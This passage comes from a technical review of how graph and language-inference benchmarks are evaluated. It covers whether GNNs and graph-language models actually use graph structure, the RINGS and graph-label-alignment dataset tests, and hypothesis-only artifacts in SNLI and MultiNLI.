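One experiment tested when GNNs have an advantage by using two kinds of artificial graphs, stars and densely connected cliques. When the features separated the two classes cleanly, every model was nearly perfect. When the features were pure noise, the MLP fell to chance and the GNNs did much better. The GNNs also did better when 20% of the feature information was corrupt. But telling a star from a clique is a very easy structural task, so these results don't show that GNNs could use subtler patterns in how real news spreads.

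### Why a GNN may use edges that hurt it

Training does not always bring a GNN's neighbor weights to zero when the edges are useless, and Bechler-Speicher and colleagues show why. They analyze a GNN with one layer and no nonlinearity, which adds up its results over all the nodes. Each node's features count once for the node itself and once for each of its neighbors, so the output is

$$f = \sum_i (w_1 + d_i w_2) \cdot x_i$$

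where $x_i$ stands for the features of node $i$, $d_i$ is its number of neighbors, $w_1$ is the weight on a node's own features and $w_2$ the weight on its neighbors' features.

Gradient descent, the usual training method, can make a model rely on the graph even when the correct label depends only on the plain sum of the features and the natural solution is $w_2 = 0$. It tends towards the smallest weights that separate the classes by a fixed margin. If every node has $r$ neighbors, a change in $w_2$ affects the output $r$ times as much as the same change in $w_1$, so the smallest weights have $w_2 = r w_1$. With $r = 10$, each node's features get a total weight of $w_1 + 10 \times 10 w_1 = 101 w_1$, about 99% of which comes through the edges.

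This does no harm while every node has the same number of neighbors, because every node still counts equally. But if the trained model is applied to a graph where some nodes have no neighbors, those nodes count for only 1/101 as much as nodes with ten, even though the labels still depend equally on all of them. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues prove that a change in the kind of graph can produce an error rate of at least 25%, even with unlimited training data and the same rule for the labels.

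In experiments with full GNNs, the type of graph affected accuracy when the edges were irrelevant, and graphs whose nodes all had the same number of neighbors lowered accuracy the least. A GNN may therefore score lower than an MLP because it uses an informative graph badly.

### Separating the graph from the extra parameters

Graph-language models are language models that also receive the output of a graph encoder, which makes it harder to tell which part of the model is responsible for a good score. Petkar and colleagues tested two of them, GraphToken and TEA-GLM. In both, a graph neural network (GNN) turns a node and its neighborhood into a vector. A linear layer, the projector, then converts that vector into ten vectors of the kind the language model uses to represent words. The language model receives these along with the node's text and a question about the node's category. Training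 adjusts the added parts and leaves the language model's own weights fixed.

Training these parts could help even if the graph were useless. For example, the ten vectors might steer the model towards common categories or towards the right answer format. The soft-prompt baseline tests for this. It puts trainable vectors in the same place, but they are the same for every item and carry no information about the graph. Suppose a language model scores 60% alone, 75% with a trained graph encoder and 74% with a soft prompt. The graph can then take credit for at most one of the 15 extra points. (These scores are invented.)

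The real results, as percentages of correct answers, were as follows. The last three rows all use the language model Llama3-8B.

| Model | Computers | Photo | History | Arxiv | Cora | CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 93.9 | 95.7 | 82.9 | 73.5 | 87.0 | 72.1 |
| GraphToken | 76.1 | 76.6 | 85.9 | 75.5 | 86.7 | 53.2 |
| TEA-GLM | 73.1 | 70.5 | 81.6 | 73.1 | 82.3 | 48.1 |
| Soft prompt | 74.3 | 74.9 | 85.0 | 76.0 | 28.7 | 18.2 |

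On the first four datasets, the soft prompt came within two points of GraphToken or beat it. Petkar and colleagues call these datasets "semantically sufficient", meaning that the text alone is enough. They call Cora and CiteSeer "structurally sufficient", because GNNs did well on them and the soft prompt did badly.

A linear probe supports their account of Cora and CiteSeer. They froze a trained graph-language model and trained a linear classifier to predict the category from its projector's output vectors. The classifier was nearly as accurate as the whole model, so on these two datasets the language model added almost nothing to the information the encoder had already extracted.

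### Are the datasets "sufficient" in the way the labels suggest?

The label "structurally sufficient" is too strong. Petkar and colleagues describe their GNNs as relying only on the graph's topology, but the formulas in their appendix show that these networks start from the node features and average them over the neighbors. The GCN row therefore measures the combined effect of features and edges. The linear probe has the same problem, since its encoder also received the features. Its result shows that the language model was unnecessary, but doesn't show that structure alone was enough.

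Label propagation is a structure-only baseline in which unlabeled nodes repeatedly take on the labels of their neighbors. In 2018 experiments by Shchur and colleagues, it scored 74.4% on Cora, where a GCN scored 81.5% and an MLP 58.2%. On CiteSeer it scored 67.8%, against 71.9% for the GCN and 59.1% for the MLP. With few training labels, structure alone reached most of the GCN's accuracy on both datasets and outperformed the MLP, which used only the features.

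The text-only scores on Cora and CiteSeer are also suspiciously low. CiteSeer has six categories, so the score of 18.2% there is barely better than guessing, even though the language model can read the paper it is classifying. On Cora, the tuned MLP of Katsman and colleagues reached 69.4% from word counts alone. The text-only soft prompt received only one pass through the training data, and any answer that did not begin with a category name counted as wrong. Either might have lowered its scores, although GraphToken trained under the same conditions and did far better. Scores this low can't show that the text is insufficient for the task.

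The label "semantically sufficient" fits History and Arxiv, where all the models scored about the same. It fits Computers and Photo badly, because the GCN beat the soft prompt by about 20 points on both. If those scores are comparable, the text was not enough, and the graph-language models failed to use a graph that would have helped them. But the scores may not be comparable. The prompt for Photo lists 12 categories, while the standard Amazon Photo dataset has eight, so the GNNs and the language models may have been tested on different versions of the dataset.

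### A benchmark with the graph written out as text

Petkar and colleagues built a benchmark, CLEGR, to require both language and graph structure. It consists of 1,000 fictional subway networks, averaging about 27 stations each, and two sets of questions. The 22,000 fact questions mostly ask for a property of a station or line, such as which music plays at a station. The 32,248 reasoning questions involve counting, comparing or finding routes, such as finding the length of the shortest path between two stations that avoids dirty ones. Because the networks are fictional, a language model can't answer from memory.

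The graph-language models and the soft-prompt baselines both did very well on the fact questions. Both did much worse on the reasoning questions, where the graph encoders brought little or no benefit. The same happened on networks about three times as large. On the reasoning questions in a companion set about computer networks, the scores with Llama3-8B were 52.3% for GraphToken, 48.2% for the soft prompt and 47.9% for TEA-GLM.

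Every model tested on CLEGR, including the soft-prompt baseline, received a prompt that listed all the stations and all the connections between them. The baseline therefore had the graph as text, even though it had no graph encoder. Because it matched the other models, the result is evidence that these encoders add little when the language model can already read the connections. It doesn't show that the questions can be answered without structure. Testing that would require removing both the encoder and the connections listed in the prompt.

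The encoders were also at a disadvantage on CLEGR because they pooled the vectors of all the stations into a single representation of the network before passing it on. This single representation may preserve how many stations are clean, but it conveys poorly which stations connect to which. An encoder that kept the stations separate might do better.

### Language models with and without the neighbors

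Xu, You and Ma (2025), in *When Structure Doesn't Help*, varied how much of the graph a language model received. They started with LLaGA, a method that arranges a node's neighbors in a tree of fixed shape and adds numbers that encode each neighbor's position. They call this template Neighborhood Detail. The Hop Neighbor template gives the model a random sample of neighbors without positions, and Center Only gives it only the node itself. Most experiments used Vicuna-7B. These are the node classification accuracies, in percent.

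| Dataset | Neighborhood Detail | Hop Neighbor | Center Only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 88.1 | 88.6 | 85.4 |
| CiteSeer | 80.3 | 80.2 | 77.7 |
| PubMed | 92.6 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
| School | 66.4 | 82.0 | 91.1 |
| Roman Empire | 48.6 | 59.7 | 62.2 |
| Amazon Ratings | 41.0 | 41.7 | 40.4 |
| Products | 83.5 | 83.9 | 80.1 |
| ArXiv | 75.7 | 75.4 | 74.5 |

Xu and colleagues describe both simpler templates as free of structure, but Hop Neighbor still uses the edges to decide which nodes to include. Its good results show that the tree and the position numbers are unnecessary. Center Only is the one template that tests whether the graph is also unnecessary. It scored about three points lower on Cora, CiteSeer and Products, and one point lower on ArXiv, so neighbors helped a little on these four datasets.

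Center Only has the best average over the first six datasets, 75.3%, but mainly because of School and Roman Empire. In both datasets, connected nodes tend to have different labels, so a neighbor's text can mislead a model that treats it as more text about the node itself.

The Center Only scores on Cora and CiteSeer are also the best evidence that the soft-prompt scores of 28.7% and 18.2% were unrepresentative, because different data splits are unlikely to explain gaps of more than 55 points.

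In an earlier study, *Can LLMs Effectively Leverage Graph Structural Information through Prompts in Text-Attributed Graphs*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to classify computer science papers. Adding the titles and known labels of each paper's neighbors raised accuracy from 69.8% to 74.3% when the prompt included little text about the paper, but only from 74.0% to 75.1% when it included plenty. Neighbors thus mostly made up for missing text, as they may have done for the GCN that was given only 100 words on Amazon Computers. ChatGPT in 2023 was much weaker than current models, so the sizes of these effects may have changed.

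Xu and colleagues extend their claim to molecules, comparing an MLP with three GNNs as the component that feeds a language model. On an HIV dataset, all four scored between 96.8% and 96.9%. But only about 3.5% of its molecules are active against the virus, so a model that always answered "inactive" would score about the same. On the other two molecular datasets, every score was between 52% and 60% on a yes-or-no question. These results can't show that structure is unnecessary, because it is unclear whether any of the models learned much.

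### How unneeded architectures earn credit

Researchers have a strong incentive to tune a new model but little incentive to tune the baselines they compare it with. Many copy baseline scores from earlier papers, which is why the MLP's 44.9% was still being reported six years later. Older GNNs used as baselines are often poorly tuned too. After slight retuning, the standard GNNs in *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines* matched or beat recent graph transformers, a more elaborate type of model, on 17 of 18 datasets.

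Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022) note in *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?* that standard GNNs scored poorly on a few datasets of graphs whose connected nodes usually have different labels, and that researchers used these scores to justify special architectures for such graphs. Two of the usual datasets, Squirrel and Chameleon, contain many duplicate nodes, so models could see copies of test nodes during training. *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily* reports that removing the duplicates changed GNN performance a great deal, and that standard GNNs almost always beat the special ones on a new set of graphs.

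GNNs are still useful for some problems. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) credits them with advances in drug discovery and weather forecasting that simpler methods could not have produced, though it also says they are sometimes just an elaborate way to match a strong baseline. GNNs also had a clear lead on some standard benchmarks from the beginning. On ogbn-products, a large network of Amazon products, *Open Graph Benchmark* (2020) reports 61.1% for an MLP and higher scores for GNNs.

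Even there, the size of the lead depends on how well the baseline uses the features. The Center Only template, with a language model instead of the MLP, scored 80.1% on a version of the same product network. The two experiments may have used different splits, and the original split is hard because it separates training products from test products by popularity. If the splits match, the language model gained 19 points over the MLP by making better use of the product descriptions, and a researcher who used only the MLP as a baseline would have attributed those points to the graph.

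## How can one test whether a graph dataset needs both its features and its structure?

A GNN's lead over an MLP may not come from the edges. RINGS (Relevant Information in Node features and Graph Structure), a procedure from Coupette and colleagues, tests whether it does by keeping the model fixed and changing the data. Graph label alignment, a quicker method from 2026, trains small classifiers on a summary of the features and a summary of the structure. The two methods disagree about several popular datasets, mostly because they compare different things.

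### Changing the data and keeping the model

RINGS applies to graph classification and compares the original dataset with five altered versions.

| Version | Edges | Node features |
|---|---|---|
| Original | original | original |
| Empty graph | none | original |
| Complete graph | every node joined to every other | original |
| Random graph | random | original |
| Complete features | original | a unique label for each node |
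| Random features | original | random numbers |

A version with all features set to zero is possible on paper, but GNNs can't learn from it.

Coupette and colleagues trained three common GNNs (GCN, GAT and GIN) on each version of 13 datasets. They tuned each network separately for each version, because settings chosen for the original data might work less well on the altered data. They then trained each tuned network 100 times with different data splits and random seeds. For each version, they used the distribution of 100 scores from the network with the best average. They report 273 tuned models, although 13 datasets, six versions and three networks make only 234. Seven versions would make 273, so the count may include the version that GNNs can't learn from.

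Performance separability is the distance between two of these distributions:

$$\xi(\varphi, \varphi') = \mathbb{D}\left(P_{\varphi}, P_{\varphi'}\right)$$

where $\varphi$ and $\varphi'$ are two versions of the dataset, $P_{\varphi}$ and $P_{\varphi'}$ are their score distributions, and $\mathbb{D}$ is a method for comparing distributions. The experiments use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. For any given score, one can count what share of the runs fall below it in each version, and the statistic is the largest difference between these shares. If 90 of the 100 runs without edges score below 70%, but only 20 of the runs on the original data do, the statistic is at least 0.7.

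A permutation test checks whether chance could produce such a difference. It shuffles the 200 scores, splits them into two random groups of 100, and recalculates the statistic. Repeating this 10,000 times shows how often chance alone gives a difference as large as the real one. Two versions are separable if this happens less than 1% of the time, with a stricter threshold to allow for the many comparisons within each dataset.

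If a task needs both sources, the original version should score separably higher than all five altered versions. If it needs only structure, the original has to beat only the three versions with altered edges. If it needs only features, it has to beat only the two with altered features.

### Three datasets pass

COLLAB, MolHIV and NCI1 met the requirement for a task that needs both features and structure, and Peptides came close. Five datasets (AIDS, DD, Proteins, Reddit-B and Reddit-M) did not meet the requirement for any kind of task. The table gives the best average AUROC for some of the 13 datasets. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a random positive item a higher score than a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

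| Dataset | Original | Empty graph | Random graph | Complete features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 | 0.843 | 0.679 | 0.701 | 0.731 |
| MolHIV | 0.777 | 0.590 | 0.654 | 0.691 |
| COLLAB | 0.949 | 0.905 | 0.929 | 0.855 |
| Enzymes | 0.828 | 0.840 | 0.758 | 0.730 |
| DD | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.830 | 0.773 |
| Reddit-B | 0.846 | 0.749 | 0.875 | 0.862 |

On Enzymes, where models sort enzymes into six classes, removing the edges raised the best accuracy from 57.2% to 61.5%, which agrees with the earlier result of Bechler-Speicher and colleagues. The gain in AUROC was much smaller, and it was no longer significant when Coupette and colleagues used a different test statistic or a stricter threshold. We can safely conclude only that these GNNs gained nothing from the edges.

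Other verdicts depend on what the features contain. COLLAB's graphs are networks of physicists who have written papers together. The dataset has no features of its own, so the GNNs receive each node's number of neighbors as its feature, and this number stays the same when the edges are removed. COLLAB's pass therefore shows that the GNNs used more than these counts, but not that the task needs two independent sources of information. Reddit-B has the same kind of features, so its GNNs still received the original neighbor counts after the edges were randomized. DD had no informative features in these experiments, so it was bound to fail the requirement for features, although a version with 89 node features exists.

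Accuracy can mislead here too. On Proteins, where the task is to tell enzymes from other proteins, the best accuracy on the original data was 60.3%, close to the score of about 59% from always predicting "enzyme". Replacing the features with unique labels raised accuracy to 72.3%, but AUROC fell slightly, from 0.782 to 0.758. The networks evidently ranked the proteins fairly well on the original data but placed the cutoff between the two classes badly, so the higher accuracy does not show that the original features did harm.

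A dataset can pass this test without any synergy between its features and structure. If each supplies some information of its own, the original version will beat all the others. Random features can't rule this out, because they erase both the graph's original set of features and their assignment to nodes. Shuffling the original features among the nodes of each graph would erase only the assignment. RINGS defines this shuffle, but Coupette and colleagues use it only for their other measure, mode complementarity, and did not train networks on the shuffled data.

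### Do the two sources describe the same pattern?

Mode complementarity needs no labels and no training. It asks whether nodes that are close together in the graph also have similar features. For each graph, one calculates the distance between every pair of nodes twice, once from the edges and once from the features, and divides each set of distances by its largest value. With the norm that the experiments use, complementarity is the average difference between the two:

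$$\gamma = \frac{1}{n^2 - n}\sum_{i \neq j} \left| D_S(i,j) - D_F(i,j) \right|$$

where $n$ is the number of nodes and $D_S$ and $D_F$ are the structural and feature distances. The result lies between 0 and 1.

The three papers from the first section serve as an example. Paper A has features (1, 1) and cites paper B, which has features (4, 0), and paper C, which has features (2, 0). For simplicity, the structural distance here is the number of steps between two papers.

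| Pair | Steps | $D_S$ | Feature distance | $D_F$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 0.5 | 3.16 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| A, C | 1 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| B, C | 2 | 1.0 | 2.00 | 0.63 | 0.37 |

The average difference is 0.31. The experiments use diffusion distance instead of counting steps between nodes. Two nodes are close by this measure if something spreading along the edges from each would reach the rest of the graph in similar ways. This spreading resembles how a GNN passes information.

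High complementarity is not enough to make a dataset useful. IMDB-M, a dataset of actors' collaborations, has the highest average of the 13, at 0.73, but most of its graphs are so densely connected that nearly all nodes are equally far apart. Coupette and colleagues therefore also calculate a diversity score for each source:

$$\Delta = 1 - \left|1 - 2\bar{D}\right|$$

where $\bar{D}$ is the average normalized distance within that source. If all nodes are in the same place, or all are equally far apart, the diversity is 0. IMDB-M's structural diversity is only 0.09.

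The final recommendations, which combine both measures, are to keep MolHIV, NCI1 and Peptides; to find better tasks or data models for AIDS, DD, MUTAG, Reddit-B and Reddit-M; and to drop Enzymes, Proteins, COLLAB, IMDB-B and IMDB-M. COLLAB passes the performance test, but the recommendation is to drop it because both its sources have low diversity.

Complementarity ignores the labels, so it can't show that either the features or the structure is relevant to the task. Even features of pure noise would differ from the structure. Complementarity is better suited to finding datasets that might support a good task than to judging their existing tasks.

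### Scoring each source with a quick probe

In *Graph Label Alignment*, Akula, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2026) measure how well simple classifiers can predict the label from a summary of either the features or the structure alone. This takes much less compute than tuning dozens of GNNs.

Structural label alignment (SLA) is the mean accuracy of two classifiers, logistic regression and a support vector machine, when they are given only the structure of each graph, summarized in 48 numbers. These numbers include node and edge counts, statistics on neighbors and triangles, and a few eigenvalues that reflect how well connected the graph is. Feature label alignment (FLA) is the classifiers' mean accuracy when they are given only the average of each graph's node features. Both scores are measured with ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the graphs into ten parts and tests the classifiers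 on each part after training them on the other nine.

The third quantity, Delta-graph, compares the probes with trained graph models:

$$\Delta_{\text{graph}} = \text{Acc}(\text{best trained graph model}) - \max(\text{SLA}, \text{FLA})$$

The candidates for the best model were GCN, GAT, GraphSAGE and a graph transformer called GPS. The best model scored below the better probe on seven of 19 datasets with node features and gained at most two points over it on three others. The difference ranged from −15.4 points on MUTAG to +43.3 on Letter-High, a dataset of letters drawn as graphs.

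Akula and colleagues also report that the average of SLA and FLA predicts which datasets will be easy. Across the 19 datasets, its correlation with GCN accuracy is 0.944. Much of this reflects the number of classes, which ranges from two to 100, since any method scores lower when there are more possible answers. Among the 12 datasets with two classes, the published scores give a correlation of 0.76. Excluding the AIDS dataset, which almost every method solves, lowers the correlation to 0.39. The probes may still be useful for examining a single dataset, but they are much weaker at ranking comparable datasets.

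The choice of summaries also limits the scores. When Akula and colleagues added the spread and skewness of each feature to its average, FLA rose from 36.4% to 51.1% on Enzymes and from 5.7% to 21.5% on COIL-DEL, a dataset of object pictures in 100 classes. They therefore treat low scores as lower bounds on the information in a source.

### Twins: when only the pairing matters

Low scores on both probes could mean that the labels are noise, that the probes are weak, or that the answer depends on how features and structure are combined. Akula and colleagues built the Twins datasets to isolate the last case. They start with a random graph of 100 nodes and three types of node features, each given to a third of the nodes. In one twin, the types follow the nodes' positions. For example, one type might go to the best-connected third, another to the middle third and the last to the rest. In the other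 twin, the same features are scattered at random. Because the twins have the same edges and the same collection of features, neither the edges nor the features alone can distinguish them, just as neither input alone determines the output of XOR.

Akula and colleagues tested five models that pool their node representations into a single graph representation before choosing a label. On the two-class tasks, where chance is 50%, the models scored between 43.0% and 49.8%. The three-class tasks add a second position rule as the extra class. Scores there ranged from 27.6% to 33.1%, where chance is 33.3%. They suggest that pooling loses the connection between a node's features and its position.

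The probe scores suggest a problem with the experiment. The paper describes SLA and FLA as near chance on Twins, but on the two-class tasks they are 27.3% and 24.7%, while guessing would score about 50%. To score this far below chance, a classifier must have learned something that points to the wrong answer.

The likely cause is that cross-validation puts most twins in different folds. Suppose the classifier is being tested on a graph with label 1. Its twin has label 0 and exactly the same structural summary. With ten folds, there is a 90% chance that the twin is in the training data. A classifier that memorizes its training examples will find a perfect match and answer 0, which is wrong. In the other 10% of cases it has seen neither twin and can only guess. Its expected accuracy is therefore

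$$0.9 \times 0\% + 0.1 \times 50\% = 5\%$$

A classifier unaffected by individual examples would score 50%, and real classifiers fall in between. Even a linear one will tend to favor the wrong label. If the training data contained both twins, their labels would cancel out, but removing the test graph leaves only the twin with the opposite label. A score around 25% is therefore unsurprising. The three-class scores of 14.1% and 12.0% also fit this explanation. Separate results for the two classifiers would help to confirm it, since the one that memorizes more should score lower.

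The trained graph models may have had the same problem. All 50 of their published scores, for five models on ten tasks, are below chance. If pooling had only destroyed the relevant information, some scores should have been slightly above chance by luck. If the split also put one twin in the training data and the other in the test data, memorizing the training graphs would lower the scores.

Pooling does not have to lose the pairing between features and nodes either. Three nodes in a row with features $a$, $b$ and $c$ have the same feature sum, $a + b + c$, as a copy with $a$ and $b$ swapped. If each node first sums its neighbors' features, as in a simple GNN, both end nodes of the original graph receive $b$ and the middle node receives $a + c$, for a total of $a + 2b + c$. The total for the copy is $2a + b + c$. A network that sums over its nodes after one round of message passing can therefore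 distinguish the two graphs. Averaging over neighbors also gives different totals.

The same reasoning applies to the Twins tasks that assign one feature type to the best-connected nodes. Those nodes pass their features to more neighbors, so their type should count for more in the total. Surprisingly, trained networks could not learn this. A fair repeat of the experiment would keep all variants of a graph in the same fold, which would show whether pooling caused the failure.

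### Why the two methods disagree

Coupette and colleagues would keep MolHIV and NCI1 as benchmarks and drop Enzymes. Delta-graph seems to suggest the reverse.

| Dataset | RINGS AUROC, original | RINGS AUROC, no edges | Best trained model (Akula) | SLA | FLA | Delta-graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolHIV | 0.777 | 0.590 | 74.5% | 76.7% | 63.8% | −2.2 |
| NCI1 | 0.843 | 0.679 | 69.4% | 68.5% | 59.8% | +0.9 |
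| Enzymes | 0.828 | 0.840 | 50.7% | 35.6% | 36.5% | +14.1 |

RINGS holds the set of networks and the tuning procedure fixed and changes the information in the data. When the score falls, the lost information is the obvious explanation. Delta-graph changes the information, the model and the training at once. The trained model gets the full features and structure, while each probe gets a short summary of one or the other. If the trained model scores higher, it may have used the edges, but it may also have made better use of the features.

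On Enzymes, the trained models beat the feature probe by 14.1 points when the probe uses only the average of the node features. With spread and skewness added, the probe scores 51.1%, slightly more than the best trained model, which would make delta-graph about −0.4. The apparent gain from graph learning came from a weak feature summary, and the corrected result no longer conflicts with RINGS.

The confusion over MolHIV and NCI1 arises because Akula and colleagues describe Delta-graph as the gain over the "best no-graph probe", but SLA, the structural probe, is computed from the edges. SLA was the stronger probe on both datasets, as it was on seven of the ten datasets where the trained models gained at most two points. A low Delta-graph there means that the models did no better than 48 summary numbers, most of which describe the edges, not that a model could do without the edges. Comparing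 the trained model with FLA alone comes closer to testing whether the edges are needed, and the model leads by 9.6 points on NCI1. That fits the RINGS finding that structure matters, although the comparison with Enzymes shows that such a lead is only suggestive.

Delta-graph can also be too low because the trained models are weak. The GIN in the RINGS experiments scored 76.9% on NCI1, more than eight points above the same SLA, though the two papers used different data splits. Akula and colleagues did not test GIN, and their models averaged over the nodes by default. An average does not directly show how many nodes a graph has, whereas the structural probe is given that number.

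The −2.2 on MolHIV means very little. Active molecules are so rare that always answering "inactive" would be about 96% accurate, and both the probe and the trained models score more than 19 points lower. They probably gave extra weight to the rare active molecules, which can be sensible but makes plain accuracy a poor basis for comparison. The drop in AUROC from 0.777 to 0.590 in RINGS is much better evidence.

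### Related tests

RINGS was not the first method to alter graph datasets systematically. Liu, Cantürk and colleagues (2022), in *Taxonomy of Benchmarks in Graph Representation Learning*, applied 13 changes to 49 datasets, six to the features and seven to the edges. Some are more selective than those in RINGS. For example, one rewires half the edges but preserves each node's number of neighbors, and another cuts a graph into small pieces to remove long-range connections. For each change, they record

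$$\log_2 \frac{\text{AUROC after the change}}{\text{AUROC on the original}}$$

A fall from 0.80 to 0.50 gives −0.68. The results for all the changes form a dataset's sensitivity profile, and the method groups datasets with similar profiles. This can show that several benchmarks in a collection test the same ability. The method also covers node classification, which RINGS and graph label alignment leave out.

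In 2024, Li and colleagues proposed a measure of a dataset's effectiveness that is closer to Delta-graph. As Akula and colleagues describe it, the measure uses the gap between methods that take the graph into account and simpler baselines that use only the structure or only the attributes. It also comes with artificial datasets in which one can control how strongly the structure and the attributes each correlate with the labels. Like Delta-graph, the gap depends on the quality of the baselines.

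*Measuring Structure in Graph Benchmark Datasets Using Graph Invariants* (von Moos, Alain and Rieck, 2026) tests a stronger simple baseline on 26 datasets. It gives graph invariants and features to XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. A graph invariant is a number that depends only on the graph's structure and not on the order in which the nodes are listed, such as the sum of the shortest distances between all pairs of nodes. The feature input is either the sum of the features over all nodes, or that sum together with the sums after each of several rounds of passing features to neighbors. The second version imitates a GNN without trainable parts.

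XGBoost with the neighbor sums and invariants was not significantly worse than the best published method on three established collections of datasets. On a new set of problems about maximum flow through a network, it beat all the reported models by a wide margin. On BACE, a set of molecules, the plain sum of the features did as well as the full combination, so there is little reason to use a graph model on this dataset.

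Von Moos and colleagues advise that if invariants don't improve on the features alone, structure probably plays only a marginal role. Twins are a counterexample, because their label depends on the structure even though both have the same invariants. Neighbor sums can capture this kind of pairing, as the example with three nodes shows, so they are worth checking separately. Von Moos and colleagues also caution against attributing a gain from invariants directly to structural information, since features and structure often overlap.

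### A practical order of tests

The quickest step, which takes minutes, is to check whether the dataset's features come from its edges, as in COLLAB, and whether one answer is so common that accuracy is uninformative, as in MolHIV. Related items, such as twins, should be in the same fold, and the test should use the same kind of data split as the benchmark. On BBBP, a set of molecules, switching from a random split to one that kept structurally related molecules together lowered SLA measured by AUROC from 0.80 to 0.60, and a GCN's AUROC from 0.93 to 0.65.

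The next step is to run quick probes of the features and the structure. On NCI1, which has 4,110 graphs, one pass of both probes took Akula and colleagues 19 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 351 seconds for a single training run of each of the four graph models. Because the probes are so fast, it makes sense to try several summaries of the features. It also makes sense to report SLA and FLA separately, because their maximum doesn't show which source produced it. If a feature probe already matches the best published models, the benchmark can't show that those models benefit from edges.

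XGBoost is a good next baseline, first with summed features, then with neighbor sums and finally with invariants. Von Moos and colleagues found that a GIN could finish at most one round of tuning in the time XGBoost took to finish all its rounds. Calculating the invariants takes longer on large or dense graphs, but it only has to be done once, and there is a smaller set of invariants for those graphs.

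Retraining GNNs on altered data is worthwhile only after that. RINGS tried 64 combinations of settings and seeds with five-fold cross-validation, which is 320 training runs for each network on each version of the dataset. With three networks and six versions, this comes to 5,760 runs per dataset, not counting the 100 repetitions of each tuned model. One can answer the main questions with a smaller experiment that uses one good network and four versions: the original, one without edges, one without informative features, and one with the features shuffled among the nodes of each graph. With the same tuning, this takes 1,280 runs.

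If the score stays about as high without edges, or without informative features, this network does not need that source to do well on the dataset. If both removals lower the score but shuffling doesn't, the network benefits from both sources but not from how features are matched to nodes. Models that use the graph can score higher on such a benchmark, but a model that summarizes each source separately might do just as well. If shuffling also lowers the score, the pairing of features and nodes carries information that the network can use, which is the best reason to test a graph architecture on that dataset.

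## Why can language tests be answered from part of the text?

In the graph datasets, one source was often unnecessary because it repeated information in the other. Language datasets can also be answered from part of the text because people or models write part of each item with the right answer in mind, and their wording can reveal it.

### How hypotheses reveal their labels

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) contains about 570,000 pairs of sentences. Its makers showed crowdworkers a photo caption, the premise, and asked for three hypotheses: one that had to be true, one that might be true and one that could not be. One premise describes a woman who is selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. Slightly reworded, the three hypotheses for it are:

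| Label | Hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Entailment | The loading dock has at least three people on it. |
| Neutral | She sells the sticks to support her family. |
| Contradiction | She is not accepting payment for the sticks. |

They show habits that *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found throughout the dataset. To write a hypothesis that must be true, workers made the premise vaguer, replacing an exact number with "at least" or "dog" with "animal". To write one that might be true, they added a detail, such as a purpose. To contradict the premise, they used words like "not" and "nobody", or an activity such as sleeping that rules out most others. The instructions may have encouraged these habits, since their sample hypotheses included "animals", "outdoors" and the purpose "to catch a stick". Length was also a clue, because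 neutral hypotheses tended to be long and entailed ones short.

Even the most informative words are rare, but a classifier can combine many weak clues. In 2018, three groups independently trained classifiers on the hypothesis alone. Gururangan and colleagues used counts of words and word pairs. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) used a neural network that processes the words in order. *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data* (Tsuchiya, 2018) used Naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each word as separate evidence. The table gives their accuracies on three datasets.

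| Dataset | Most common label | Gururangan | Poliak | Tsuchiya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% | 63.3% |
| MultiNLI | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% | – |
| SICK | 56.7–56.9% | – | 56.9% | 56.7% |

On SNLI, the neural network scored only six points higher than Naive Bayes, so most of the clues must be in single words. MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI with premises from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other sources, has weaker clues but still has many.

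Poliak and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only model on ten datasets, and on six it clearly beat always guessing the most common label. The gains were largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two for which people wrote hypotheses to fit a given label. But hypotheses not written by hand can have the same problem. In one dataset, a program filled in templates to produce sentences such as "The judge was aware of the dismissing." The hypothesis-only model scored 86.6% on this dataset, higher than the 80.6% of the best previously published model that used both sentences. Judges usually know what they are dismissing, so general knowledge may often be enough to answer without the premise.

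Tsuchiya suggests that SICK avoided the problem because its makers derived its sentences with fixed rules. That may be right, but Tsuchiya's classifier may instead have had too little data to learn much. SICK has only 4,500 training pairs, compared with about 550,000 in SNLI. More than half of SICK's labels are "neutral", and the classifier answered "neutral" on all but eight of the 4,927 test items.

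### Easy and hard items

To measure how much the clues helped full models, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set in two. They called an item "easy" if their hypothesis-only classifier had labeled it correctly and "hard" otherwise. The best of the three inference models they tested scored 93.4% on the easy items of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MultiNLI, it scored 87.6% on the easy items and 64.1% on the hard ones.

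They conclude that such models rely heavily on clues in the hypothesis and owe most of their success to the easy items. The drop is large enough to show that overall accuracy overstated the models' ability. The share of correct answers that came from easy items is weaker evidence, because about two thirds of the SNLI items are easy. A model that did equally well on both groups would get 67% of its correct answers from the easy items, and this one got about 72%. On the hard items, the clues in the hypothesis tend to point to the wrong label, but the model still scored far above the one third expected from guessing, so it must have used the premise there.

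The hard items also contain clues. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction that contains "no" makes the word a sign that the label is not contradiction.

Tsuchiya made the same kind of split and then replaced every word of the premises with a symbol for an unknown word, without retraining the models. On the easy items, one network's accuracy fell from 90.1% to 56.7% and another's from 87.8% to 66.0%. These drops suggest that the networks could answer some of these items correctly without the premise but normally used it, unless the strange input itself caused most of the errors. Tsuchiya instead takes the remaining accuracy as proof that the networks work as hypothesis-only classifiers on these items.

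Srikanth and Rudinger's RoBERTa scored 91% on SNLI in 2022, several points above the models that Gururangan and colleagues tested. With the hypothesis alone, it scored 70%, only about one point above the best hypothesis-only score from 2018, so the later progress probably came from better use of the premise.

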